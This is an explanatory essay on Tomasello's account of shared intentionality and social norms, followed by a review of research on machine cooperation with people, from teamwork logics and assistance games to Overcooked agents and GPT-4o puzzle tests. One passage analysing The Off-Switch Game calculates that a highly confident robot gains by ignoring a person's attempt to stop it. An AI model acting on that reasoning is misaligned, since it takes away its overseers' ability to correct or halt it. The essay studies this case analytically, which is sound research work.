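Norms need people to enforce them, and this creates a new kind of free riding. Suppose someone steals from a camp's honey, and stopping the thief would save 10 kilos for everyone to share equally. Confronting the thief is risky, and for whoever does it, the risk is as bad as losing 1 kilo of honey. In a camp of five, that person's share of the saved honey is 2 kilos, so stopping the thief is worthwhile even if nobody helps. In a camp of 100, the share is only 0.1 kilos, so each person does better to leave it to someone else.

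The camp could punish people who fail to punish thieves, but then someone would have to punish anyone who failed to do that, and so on. Tomasello and colleagues point to models by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which people punish as a group, so that each person loses very little. If all 100 people confront the thief together and split the same total loss, each gives up 0.01 kilos and saves 0.1.

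Even then, someone who stays at home saves 0.01 kilos and still gets the honey. The others can avoid working with her instead of punishing her, and they may lose nothing by doing so. If losing partners would leave her more than 0.01 kilos worse off, she does better to join in. Partner choice can therefore still help in a large group if people notice who stayed at home.

Guilt makes a second theft less likely, and showing it signals to the others that the thief knows and accepts the norm. Even young children prefer a wrongdoer who shows guilt to one who doesn't.

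### When a puppet breaks the rules

A child who follows a rule may only be copying other people or avoiding trouble. If she corrects someone else's mistake even though it doesn't affect her, that is better evidence that she sees the rule as a norm. In the standard test of this, *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught games with invented names to 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds.

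In a game called "daxing", an adult pushed a block across a board and into a gutter with a wooden bat. She also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. A puppet called Max then announced that he would dax too, and tipped the board. In the control version, the adult presented both actions as equally good, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something. Three-year-olds said things like "It doesn't go like this!" significantly more often when the adult had treated tipping the board as a mistake. Two-year-olds didn't, but they showed a similar pattern when the researchers also counted simple commands such as "Take the stick!"

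In a further experiment, 24 three-year-olds learned a game called daxing, which used building blocks. Max then said either that he was going to dax or that he would rather build, and built something with the blocks. The children protested much more when he had said he was going to dax. They seemed to understand that the rules apply only to someone playing the game.

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a simpler explanation for such protests. Children dislike unexpected events, and they have learned that words like "No!" and "must" can make people change what they are doing. The building-block experiment is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because Max did the same familiar thing in both conditions. But building was also more surprising after he had said he was going to dax. To separate rules from surprise, Max could announce a plan that no rule covers and then do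 something else. If children protested just as much, surprise would be enough to explain their reaction.

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects that the rules defining a game are not social norms. Someone who moves a rook diagonally isn't playing chess properly but hasn't necessarily wronged anybody, whereas someone who carelessly smokes out the bees may lose the whole camp its honey. The puppet experiments are therefore better evidence that children understand conventions than that they understand what group members owe each other.

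Three-year-olds also object more often when a member of their own group breaks a convention. *The ontogeny of cultural learning* (Tomasello, 2016) suggests that children expect group members to know better and to be more committed to how "we" do things. This fits Tomasello's theory, but children may also be more surprised when someone like them does something unusual.

Children can care about conventions without always following them. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* describes a pretend tea party at which children aged three and a half chose the items they liked and then heard what someone else recommended. When the other person presented the recommendation as what people always do, the children changed their choice only 28 percent of the time, though this was still more often than when the person presented it as a personal preference.

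The order in which children develop these abilities supports the two steps less clearly than Tomasello and colleagues suggest, because two-year-olds already object to mistakes in simpler ways. Three is also the age at which children in the experiment by Gräfenhain and colleagues first behaved differently when they had an agreement with a single partner. The evidence from children therefore gives some reason to think that collaboration came before norms, but not that commitments between partners came before norms.

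### Norms in other societies

Until recently, researchers had run such experiments only with middle-class children in Europe and North America. For *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. Three were cities in Germany, India and Argentina, and five were rural communities in Namibia, Kenya, Bolivia and Argentina. Half of the children learned to sort objects by shape and the other half by colour. Each observer first watched a child who had learned the same rule, then one who had learned the other rule.

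Observers intervened about three and a half times as often when the rules differed, and the estimated rate rose in every society. Children of the Hai||om of Namibia, hunter-gatherers who settled recently, intervened the most, and children in Leipzig the least. The researchers had expected city children to intervene more than rural ones, and thought the Hai||om might not intervene at all.

The experiment shows that children in very different societies correct each other, but it is weaker evidence that they all understand the rule as a norm. In the five rural societies, children gave commands such as "Don't do it" more often than they mentioned the rule, and Rakoczy and colleagues regard such commands as ambiguous. The experiment also had no control in which the other child did the same thing without breaking a rule, so surprise could explain some of the interventions.

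Norms about sharing seem to take longer to learn. At around seven to ten years old, children from different societies begin to differ more in how generously they share, according to Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*. They worked in two villages in the Republic of the Congo, where BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo fisher-farmers. Bandongo adults said they had learned to share mainly through instruction, while BaYaka adults said they had learned mainly by watching and imitating others.

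BaYaka adults usually don't confront people who share badly. They may blame poor sharing for a failed hunt, condemn selfishness in a speech to everyone, or act out selfish behaviour to make fun of it. This lets them uphold a norm without anyone having to face the offender alone. Researchers who only count protests against individuals could therefore miss much of how a society enforces its norms.

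It is still uncertain whether children outside Western samples collaborate before they start enforcing norms. Tomasello describes a study in which one-year-olds from three very different cultures developed basic imitation skills at similar ages. That suggests an early ability to learn customs, but the children in the eight-society study were too old to show when enforcement begins. To find out, researchers would need to give two- and three-year-olds in those societies both a collaborative task and a game with a rule-breaking puppet.

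### Cultural group selection

Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich explain cooperation in large groups differently, through cultural group selection. Suppose one camp shares its honey with families that found none, and a neighbouring camp does not. In a bad year, more people in the first camp survive. That camp may grow and push the other out, or its neighbours may see its success and copy its custom. Sharing then spreads, even if people in the two camps are genetically no different in generosity.

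This works better with customs than with genes because people who move to another camp keep their genes but often adopt the local customs. Camps can therefore stay different even when people move between them, which allows selection to act on those differences.

Tomasello and colleagues accept that cultural group selection was important, but place it after their second step. They think it explains why some groups' norms and institutions replaced others, but not how people became able to create norms, because groups must already have norms before selection can favour the better ones.

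Defenders of cultural group selection could answer that selection between groups can start with much less. People would only need to copy those around them closely enough for groups to have different customs, without any shared understanding that they had agreed on anything. Tomasello and his colleagues themselves think that learning from others was probably important from the beginning of the genus *Homo*. Life in groups with customs could then have favoured individuals who were good at learning and enforcing those customs. Richerson and Boyd's theory allows for such genetic change, so the ability to create norms could be partly a result of cultural group selection.

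Tomasello and colleagues reply in part that apes don't conform strongly enough to form coherent cultural groups. This supports the claim that conformity had to increase first, but not the claim that people also needed common ground.

Cultural group selection also better explains why norms benefit groups. Boyd has pointed out that norms can in principle push people towards almost any behaviour, including behaviour that harms the group. Tomasello and his colleagues answer that norms began as judgements about good and bad partners, so they favoured cooperation from the start. But people can agree that a partner was careless when smoking out the bees and still not know whether their camp should divide the honey equally, by family or by need. If some of these rules help camps survive better than other rules do, competition between camps can favour them even if nobody knows why they work.

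### Were there large groups to begin with?

Sterelny agrees with most of the hypothesis but objects to the timing of the second step. Symbolic objects and regional styles suggest that people identified with groups perhaps 75,000 years ago. He thinks groups became large enough to make cooperation with strangers a serious problem only with farming and settled life, at the end of the Pleistocene, and that competition between groups intensified at about the same time. If he is right, the supposed causes of group-mindedness came some 60,000 years after it.

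Tomasello and colleagues reply that groups had grown much earlier. Monkeys and apes with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. Estimates based on this pattern suggest that human groups were approaching a critical size between 400,000 and 150,000 years ago, in *Homo heidelbergensis*. Tomasello and colleagues add that growth and conflict may have come at different times, with customs first helping people recognise trustworthy members of their own large group and only later distinguishing it from its enemies.

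The reply offers a possible cause of group-mindedness at the right time, but brain size is indirect evidence of group size. The reply also brings the two steps closer together, since Tomasello and his colleagues suggest that group-mindedness began in the same species that began hunting with partners. If serious conflict came later, competition between groups could explain how group-mindedness became stronger, but not how it began.

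Alternatively, people may have had to deal with strangers before any group was large. A band of 30 that met other bands a few times a year would also have needed ways to tell whom to trust. Sterelny's objection would then count against the claim that large groups were necessary, but not against the idea that conventions evolved to help strangers cooperate.

### From agreement to morality

Tomasello traces both commitments between partners and the norms of a group to a kind of agreement. Similarly, contractualist theories in moral philosophy hold that acting morally means acting as rational people would agree to act for their mutual benefit. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews evidence that people's moral judgements partly work this way.

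One theory, resource-rational contractualism, helps connect agreements to norms. Honey collectors can't negotiate before every trip, so they follow a rule that roughly matches what they would have agreed to. When the rule stops working well, they can change it by holding a new negotiation or imagining one.

In one set of experiments, people judged whether someone could accept money from a stranger to paint a neighbour's house blue without asking the neighbour. Many said yes if the sum was large enough to compensate the neighbour, and more did if the neighbour seemed reasonable and likely to agree. They apparently treated the rule about property as a substitute for an agreement, and allowed an exception when they thought the neighbour would have agreed to it.

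People can also apply this thinking to a whole group by asking, "What if everybody did that?" In another experiment, participants judged whether it was acceptable for someone to use a new kind of hook in a lake where the fish would die out if too many people used it. Their judgements, like those of children aged 4 to 11, depended on how many others wanted to use the hook. This reasoning is useful against free riding in large groups, where one person's act may do no noticeable harm.

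These experiments show how people who already live with laws and contracts reason today, not how norms first arose. Studies of young children who make agreements with a partner also provide evidence, but Le Pargneux urges caution because the samples are small and some results are mixed.

An agreement that benefits everyone can still favour the powerful. Le Pargneux and Fiery Cushman asked participants to judge situations in which two people would both gain if either did something unpleasant. The participants' moral judgements favoured the person with more bargaining power. If one family controls all the good honey trees, for example, the others might accept a rule that gives that family most of the honey, because they would otherwise get none.

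Le Pargneux contrasts contractualism with Richerson and Boyd's group-selection view, which predicts more altruism and more concern for the good of the group than contractualism does. Researchers could compare the two by asking people about a rule that helps the group but leaves some members permanently worse off. Contractualism predicts that people will find the rule hard to justify, while under group selection they would have more reason to support it.

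### Favouring one's own group

A group's norms are agreements among its members, and Tomasello and colleagues note that the group doesn't hold outsiders to them because outsiders don't share the common ground behind them. Outsiders may also miss out on the help and trust that members give each other. When groups compete, members depend on one another against what Tomasello and colleagues call the "barbarians from across the river". The process that lets people trust strangers from their own tribe therefore also gives them a reason to distrust strangers from other tribes.

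Children favour their own group from an early age. In studies that Lew-Levy and colleagues review, American children aged two and a half were more likely to share toys with people who spoke their language. Preschoolers gave more to children whose armbands and stickers matched their own, even though the researchers had assigned the colours at random. A marker alone can therefore produce favouritism, even between groups with no history of conflict. These results are not evidence that children want to harm outsiders.

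Hostility to outsiders is probably older than group norms, since chimpanzees show it too. But as far as Tomasello and colleagues know, chimpanzees don't react to another group's appearance or customs as such. Humans can recognise both friends and enemies by their accent or the way they collect honey.

Norms can also regulate cooperation with outsiders. In the Congolese villages, Bandongo hire BaYaka men to hunt for them with shotguns. The hunters keep the head, tail and guts of the animal and receive a gift agreed in advance. The two groups argue about debts and unfair shares, but they hold council meetings to settle them.

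Lew-Levy and colleagues asked children aged 5 to 17 and adults to divide resources with members of their own group and another group. Children learned the adult norms for sharing with both groups in middle childhood, although the researchers had expected them to learn the norms for their own group first. The researchers think this happens where children regularly see the two groups working together, so it may not be true of children who rarely meet outsiders.

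## How can a machine be built to act on a shared goal?

A robot that helps a person carry a table upstairs has much the same problems as a human partner. The two must agree on which table to move, coordinate their movements and notice if the other has given up. Engineers were working on these problems long before today's language models. They have written rules for teamwork, programmed machines to infer a joint goal from what people do, built machines to help with a goal that only the person knows, and let machines learn by practising. Tomasello's conditions for a joint goal, and the roles and commitments he finds in human partners, are a useful standard for judging these solutions.

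Engineers say that a program "believes" a statement if it stores the statement as true or probable, and that it "wants" an outcome if it stores that outcome and selects actions that make it more likely. The designs work the same whether or not the program also believes and wants things as people do.

### Rules for teamwork

Two drivers who travel in convoy are working as a team. Drivers in ordinary traffic also coordinate their movements, but as Cohen and Levesque (1991) note in *Teamwork*, nobody would say that they are working as a team. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's joint intentions theory states the difference in formal logic.

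*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) imagines driver A leading driver B until B knows the way home. Even if each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this, A may realise that he doesn't know where B lives, drop the plan and speed away. Considerate drivers can lose each other too. If A makes an odd turn, B may wrongly conclude that A has given up. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on.

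The obvious repair is to treat the team as a single agent that keeps its goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. This fails because one member can find out before the others. A person who discovers that his own goal is impossible knows at once that he can drop it, but when a team member discovers it, the rest of the team doesn't know yet. Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint persistent goal by three conditions:

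- The partners mutually believe that they haven't reached the goal yet.
- They mutually believe that each of them wants to reach it.
- They mutually believe that each is either still pursuing the goal or, having privately learned that it is achieved or impossible, trying to let the other know. This lasts until they mutually believe that they have reached the goal, that they never will, or that their reason for it has gone.

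The last condition means that when B recognises his street, he has to signal before he turns off. B can also assume that A is still leading unless A signals otherwise, so an odd turn no longer breaks up the convoy. Levesque and colleagues think this also explains why contracts normally specify something to deliver. The other side has to be able to see that the work is done.

The theory captures how a joint commitment persists and much of the common ground behind it. It also explains where each partner's own intention comes from, a question Searle raised, because in its logic a joint persistent goal implies that each partner is individually committed to the goal.

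However, joint intentions theory gives partners no right to complain. In Gilbert's account, Ben owes Ana his part of the painting, and *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* lists several other accounts in which obligations bind the partners together. A program that follows the theory will tell its partner that the goal has become impossible, but the theory doesn't specify what the partner may demand if the program fails to do so. Levesque and colleagues also assume that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually, which would be difficult for two drivers without telephones.

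Joint intentions theory gives little detail about who does what. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) addresses this with a theory called SharedPlans. In its main example, Kate and Dan plan a dinner in which Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. To have a collaborative plan, they need to agree on a recipe for the whole dinner, though it may still have gaps. Each must intend that they make the dinner and that the other person's part succeeds. They also need an individual or shared plan for each dish.

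Kate doesn't have to know how Dan makes his lasagna. But they can't both use the same pan at once, so each has to look out for clashes and mention any that seem likely. Because Kate intends Dan to succeed, she also has a reason to help if he runs into trouble. An earlier version of SharedPlans, which Grosz published with Candace Sidner in 1990, did not adequately account for this commitment to a partner's success. Grosz and Kraus say that the new version has the features that Bratman's account of shared activity requires, and it doesn't use a special kind of joint intention.

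SharedPlans represents roles better than joint intentions theory does. It can also distinguish a partner from a hired worker. If Kate and Dan renovate their house and pay someone to redo the floors, they have contracted out part of their plan, and that worker doesn't need to share their goal.

Both theories were mainly specifications for people who design software. Grosz and Kraus did not intend their logic to run as a program, and researchers who built working systems had to add many details. Nicholas Jennings, who adapted joint intentions theory for industrial systems in the 1990s, had programs announce that they had reached a goal as soon as they believed it. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes how a team can set up a commitment, with one member making an explicit request and the others confirming it. According to *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), later logics of this kind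 dropped Cohen and Levesque's complicated definition of an individual intention and treated intentions as basic.

Joint intentions theory also doesn't specify exactly when to send a message. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) treats the duty to tell as part of a decision problem, in which messages can have drawbacks as well as benefits. Suppose a robot finds that a table won't fit through the door while Ana is upstairs clearing a space for it. If there is a 50 percent chance that she hasn't noticed, and she would waste ten minutes if she isn't told, saying nothing wastes five minutes of her time on average. A message that takes one minute is worth sending. If she is standing next to the robot and there is only a 5 percent chance that she hasn't noticed, saying nothing wastes half a minute on average, which is less than the message would take, so the robot does better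 to stay silent. This is more efficient, but it makes the duty depend on the value of the message, whereas someone who feels committed to a partner usually thinks the partner should be told anyway.

Researchers have also questioned whether partners need full mutual belief, the endless "I know that you know" that kept Ana and Ben exchanging notes. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (2023) gives examples of what looks like joint behaviour without it. A weaker condition, action-stamped common belief, is in a certain sense both necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. Roughly, each partner must hold the relevant beliefs when they act, but the partners don't all have to hold them at the same moment. This condition is easier for a machine to meet, and perhaps for a toddler too.

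### Inferring what "we" want

People often start cooperating without discussing it first, so a machine that can join in only after an explicit agreement will be a clumsy partner. The "imagined We" model of Stacy, Tang, Gao and colleagues lets a team settle on a goal by watching what everyone does. Each member imagines a single mind that controls the whole team, works out what that mind probably wants, and then does its own part. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) gives this imagined mind joint beliefs, desires and intentions, with the intentions depending on the beliefs and desires.

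In the simplest case only the goal is uncertain, and the procedure goes like this:

1. List the goals that "we" might have, and give each a starting probability.
2. For each goal, work out what "we" would do if one mind controlled all of us.
3. Watch what everyone does, and calculate how probable those actions would be under each goal.
4. Update the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule, *P*(goal | actions) ∝ *P*(actions | goal) × *P*(goal).
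5. Carry out one's own part of the plan for the goal that now seems to be ours, and go back to step 3.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program multiplies each goal's probability by how well that goal predicts the actions, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose Ana and a robot are about to move one of two tables, one oak and one pine, and each takes two to lift. The robot starts by assigning each table a probability of 0.5. Ana will step towards the oak table with probability 0.8 if the goal is to move it, and with probability 0.3 if the goal is to move the pine table, because she might walk around an obstacle. She takes two steps towards the oak table and then one away from it.

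| | Weight for oak | Weight for pine | Probability that "we" are moving the oak table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before Ana moves** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| **First step towards it** | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73 |
| **Second step towards it** | 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 | 0.32 / 0.365 = 0.88 |
| **A step away** | 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.064 | 0.045 × 0.7 = 0.0315 | 0.064 / 0.0955 = 0.67 |

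After Ana's first step, the robot can start towards the oak table, and its movement gives her evidence in turn. The partners' guesses therefore tend to converge, even if neither had a firm preference at the start. If Ana takes one step away from the table, the robot becomes less confident but doesn't change its choice.

*Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an "Imagined We"* (2025) tested the model in a computer game in which hunters had to corner moving prey. It compared the model with a "reward sharing" program that had learned by trial and error to hunt with others for a common reward. People and imagined-We programs performed well however many prey there were and however fast the prey moved, because the whole team settled on one animal. The reward-sharing programs did not perform consistently well. In one recorded game with four prey, the three reward-sharing hunters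 each chased a different animal and caught nothing.

The programs also hunted with people. According to the abstract of *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”*, teams of people and imagined-We hunters did about as well as all-human teams, and people found the experience similar. Both performance and experience got worse as reward-sharing hunters replaced more of the team. In one recorded game, a reward-sharing hunter kept chasing its own prey while two people chased another, until one of the people gave up on their shared target too.

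This is good evidence that a common reward isn't always enough to make a team settle on one goal. It doesn't show that learning from a common reward can't work, since a different training method might have worked better. The imagined-We hunters also had an advantage, because their designers had built in the idea that the team has a single goal.

The model addresses the objection that Bratman's conditions are too demanding for toddlers, because a hunter only has to infer what "we" want, not what each partner thinks the others think. But each hunter has its own copy of the "we", and these copies may differ for a time. When they match, the hunters have the same goal without any of them representing that they all know it. So the model captures a joint goal and the division of roles, while the team approaches common ground gradually, as its members adjust to each other.

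"Commitment" here is also weaker than Gilbert's. The team sticks to one prey because every chase makes that prey a more probable goal. If a partner turns away, an imagined-We hunter lowers the probability of the old goal and may eventually follow the partner, whereas a three-year-old who has agreed to play would more likely try to bring the partner back.

Partners can converge faster by moving in ways that are easy to read. *Interactive inference* (2022) simulates two agents that have to press the same button, either red or blue. When neither has a strong preference, they work out a joint choice from each other's movements. When one knows the right button, it takes a path that reveals its choice early, even if another path would be easier. This resembles what Tomasello calls cooperative communication, because the leader takes a harder path to give its partner useful information. But the leader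 needs the follower to succeed, so the result doesn't show whether it would inform a partner for the partner's sake.

### Helping with somebody else's goal

If Ana already knows which table she wants moved, the robot only has to find out which one, not decide with her. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues described this situation in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. In *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023) include assistance games among attempts to build parts of human social learning into machines.

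An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, acting in the same environment. After each step, both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>M</sub>; *θ*), where *s* is the state of the world, *a*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>M</sub> are what the person and the machine do, and *θ* stands for what the person wants. The person knows *θ*, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible *θ* and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Both try to maximize the total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

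The robot can therefore gain by asking. Suppose that moving the right table is worth 10, moving the wrong one is worth −10, and interrupting Ana to ask lowers the payoff by 3. After Ana's first step, the robot estimates a probability of 0.73 that she wants the oak table moved. Starting on that table now has an expected value of about 4.5, while asking first guarantees 7. After her second step, the probability rises to 0.88 and the expected value of acting to about 7.5. This is more than the 7 from asking, so the robot should move the oak table without asking.

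Ana can make this easier by acting as a teacher. Gweon and colleagues describe experiments in which a knowledgeable adult showed children one function of a complicated toy. The children inferred that the toy had no other functions, since a helpful teacher would have shown them those too. Children also adjust their own teaching to what the learner knows. When only 3 of 20 buttons on a toy played music, they pressed all 20 for a learner who knew nothing about the toy, but only the 3 working buttons for one who knew that most buttons did nothing.

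A robot that assumes Ana is teaching can learn more from each of her actions, but it will draw the wrong conclusion if she was only doing her work. Gweon and colleagues add that people start out sharing many concepts that machines don't start with. A robot may apply the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 to the wrong idea of what Ana is trying to do, and it will then go wrong even if its arithmetic is correct.

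The two players in an assistance game get the same reward, but they don't necessarily have a joint goal. Ana's goal may be to get the table upstairs, not to move it *together with* the robot, and she would be just as satisfied if it went up in a lift. The robot has no goal of its own, because its reward is defined as whatever she wants. It is more like the toddlers who handed a man his marker than the ones who played a game with him. The floor layer whom Kate and Dan hire is in a similar position, except that he also wants to be paid.

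The difference matters most when Ana objects. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses such cases. If the robot is 73 percent sure about the table and leaves Ana free to stop it, it gets 10 when it is right and 0 when she stops a mistake, or 7.3 on average. Going ahead regardless averages about 4.5, so an uncertain robot has a good reason to let Ana stop it. But if the robot is 99 percent sure and Ana makes the wrong call one time in ten, going ahead is worth 9.8 and deferring to her about 8.9, so the robot does better to ignore her.

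In an assistance game, an objection counts only as evidence about what the person wants. Between partners with a joint commitment, it also counts because it comes from a partner. If Ben goes ahead and paints despite Ana's protests because he is sure she will like the result, he has wronged her even if she does like it.

Some research combines assistance with the imagined We. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) treats a person and a robot assistant as one group agent with a shared goal and a joint plan, though the assistant may not know the goal yet. The assistant infers the shared goal that best explains both what the two have done and what the person has said. An instruction such as "bring me the other screwdriver" is one more piece of evidence about that goal. The calculation is the same as for two hunters who settle on a prey together, but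 here the goal was the person's all along, so reasoning as part of a group doesn't necessarily give a program a say in what the group does.

### Learning from practice

Each of these designs needs somebody to specify the possible goals and how people pursue them. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that bring higher rewards. Programs can practise far more often with copies of themselves than with people. This "self-play" has worked very well in competitive games, but it has an obvious weakness for cooperation.

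Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that a program can coordinate better with people if it trains with a model of how people play. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks in a cramped kitchen make and serve onion soup and get the same reward for every soup. Programs trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with a program that imitated people. The researchers then trained a new program with a partner that imitated recorded human play, and the new program coordinated better. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

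Private conventions are one reason self-play goes wrong. Suppose two cooks can pass each other on the left or the right. Both ways work, and the copies in one training run may happen to settle on the left. If a kitchen requires five arbitrary choices like this, and a new partner makes each one at random, the chance that all five match is 1 in 32. Human partners can often rely on a convention they both grew up with, and can look at each other when they have none.

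Recordings of people are expensive, so later researchers tried to do without them. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse, Kevin McKee and colleagues first trained a varied set of programs by self-play and kept copies from different stages, including clumsy early ones. They then trained a new program to work with all of them. When paired with people, it scored higher than a program trained with a model that imitated humans, and people preferred it as a partner. Training with such varied partners apparently made it depend less on any one set of habits.

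Two studies from 2025 changed how researchers interpret such results. In *OvercookedV2*, Tobias Gessler, Tin Dizdarevic and colleagues trained programs with copies of themselves, but also placed them in situations an unfamiliar partner might create. Programs from separate training runs then coordinated well. The earlier failures had come largely from unfamiliar situations, and much less from a fundamental difficulty in coordinating. Gessler and colleagues therefore concluded that the original game was a poor test. Their new version gives each cook different information and adds chance events.

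In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Kunal Jha, Wilka Carvalho and colleagues trained a program with a single partner on a huge range of automatically generated kitchen layouts, instead of varying the partner. The program then worked with people better than competing programs did. The researchers suggest that the variety of layouts taught it general norms of cooperation, by which they mean habits that work with many partners. A norm in Tomasello's sense is more than such a habit. A program-controlled cook that always gives way at a narrow gap may have no representation of how "we" do things, and won't object when someone else pushes through.

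These programs have much of the skill of working together, but they don't need a joint goal to do it. Their designers supplied the common reward, and a program can earn it by predicting how the other cook will move and adjusting its own moves to fit. That could be a refined way of using a partner as a social tool. The experiments with children suggest a better test than counting soups. Researchers could have the human cook stop halfway and see whether the program tries to bring her back, and whether it still tries when it could finish alone.

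*The SocialAI school* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) presents software for building tests closer to this one. Kovač and colleagues focus on how a program could enter an existing culture, as a child does, while much research on groups of programs examines how a culture might emerge among them. Their software generates small grid worlds based on themes from Tomasello's work on attention, communication and cultural learning. Researchers can train reinforcement learners in these worlds or have language models act in them.

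One set of experiments tests whether a program that has learned to follow pointing in one situation can do so in a new one. Another recreates a role-reversal task to measure how much a program learns about its partner's part from playing its own. A third examines the effect of scaffolding, the psychologist Jerome Bruner's term for help that an adult gradually withdraws as a child improves.

Pointing is a good test because the same gesture can mean "look in there", "give me that" or "be careful", depending on what the partners are doing. A program that has only learned to walk wherever a finger points will fail when the meaning changes. A program that passed might still work quite differently from a child. Kovač and colleagues accept this, noting that a machine might learn to play the drawing game Pictionary without reasoning as people do about what each player intends the other to think.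 They also don't claim that their worlds are enough to produce a socially competent machine. The worlds do test for the beginnings of cultural learning, which matters for collective intentionality and is largely missing from joint intentions theory, the imagined We and assistance games.

### Wanting to be understood

In all of this work, the program cooperates because its designers gave it a joint goal or a reward for the task. Toddlers who put a toy back to play again seem to want the activity itself, but critics say Tomasello doesn't specify what this motive to share consists of. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) tried to define such a motive precisely enough to program. They propose that people have drives to understand others and to be understood by them, even when they gain nothing else from it.

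Researchers have simulated perceptual crossing, an experiment that psychologists first ran with people. Two players move along a circular track they can't see. Each feels a buzz when they run into the other player, a stationary object, or a "shadow" that follows the other player at a fixed distance. Both players feel a buzz at once only when they run into each other. Pairs of people spend most of their time interacting with each other, and develop ways of taking turns so that each can tell the other is there.

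The simulated players received no reward for finding each other. Fernando and colleagues modelled the drive to understand as a form of curiosity. Each player learned to predict whether the next step would bring a buzz, and its reward depended on its confidence, *p*. A correct prediction earned 1 − *p* and a wrong one earned *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *n* is 2, a player that is 90 percent sure earns 0.1 for being right and 0.81 for being wrong. This reward favours places that seem predictable but can still surprise the player.

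They tried several rewards to implement the drive to be understood. One rewarded a player for producing a pattern of contacts and then feeling the same pattern while keeping still, as it would if the other player had copied it. A matching reward was given for copying the other player. A more general version rewarded players for influencing each other and for being influenced, without requiring an exact copy. Another rewarded a player for anticipating the other faster than it could have reacted.

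Rewards for mutual understanding made the players prefer each other's company, but curiosity alone did not. These rewards could also support cooperation even when only one player was rewarded for the task, based on what the other did. This bears on the puzzle of why individuals help others, because the player who got no task reward still benefited from the interaction.

However, a player can satisfy the drive to be understood even if its partner only copies it or responds in a regular way, as an echo would. The track contains nothing the two players can attend to together, so Fernando and colleagues say it can't test joint attention, let alone joint goals. They also chose the rewards, so the simulation shows that such a motive could work but not that humans evolved it. A more demanding test would put an object on the track that both players could sense, and check whether one would lead the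 other to it when the only reward was having shown it.

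## How well do current AI systems cooperate with people?

Good results and cooperative behavior don't show that a person and an AI system have a joint goal in Tomasello's sense. Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to help her write to the council about a broken street lamp. The letter may be better than she could have written alone, but a spell-checker improves letters too. The assistant may also ask what the council has already promised her, but it may do so only because its designers rewarded it for asking questions.

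Even joint results can mislead, depending on what researchers compare them with. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review of the field, reports a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If Ana alone gets 70 percent of some decisions right, the AI alone gets 90 percent and together they get 80 percent, the AI has helped her, but leaving the decisions to the AI would give better results. In the analysis, people and AI together did better at creating content than at making decisions.

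### Puzzles that need two players

*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) tested cooperation with four puzzles that neither player can solve alone. Both players were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the scores measure how well the model cooperates with itself, not with people. The copies exchanged written messages, looked at screenshots and had up to 30 turns. The table shows how often they succeeded in 100 conversations per puzzle, and in 50 more after the researchers added advice on collaboration to the models' instructions.

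| Puzzle | What makes it need two | Success | Success with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstract figures** | One sees four figures in order; the other has to pick them from a set of eight | 34% | 46% |
| **Map** | One sees the obstacles and the destination; the other does the moving | 55% | 68% |
| **Grid** | Both see the grid, but one can place only crosses and the other only circles | 73% | 80% |
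| **Two scenes** | Each sees a version of a picture with different objects missing | 80% | 88% |

Overall, the pairs solved 60.5 percent of the puzzles without the advice. People succeed about 70 to 96 percent of the time in related experiments, but those tasks differ too much for a precise comparison.

GPT-4o also searched the transcripts for errors, and the researchers grouped the 1,621 it found into six types. Failing to use feedback most clearly distinguished failed conversations from successful ones, occurring in 78.5 percent of those that failed and 21.5 percent of those that succeeded. In one conversation, a model submitted four figures, was told that two were wrong, tried another combination and then resubmitted the original four. In another, a checking tool reported one remaining difference in the grid, but both models declared the grids a perfect match and said the tool was wrong.

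Some models also gave in to a partner even when the models had been right. Hernandez and Wilson contrast this with people, who tend to stick too closely to their own perspective. Two partners who each defer to the other can agree quickly on a wrong answer.

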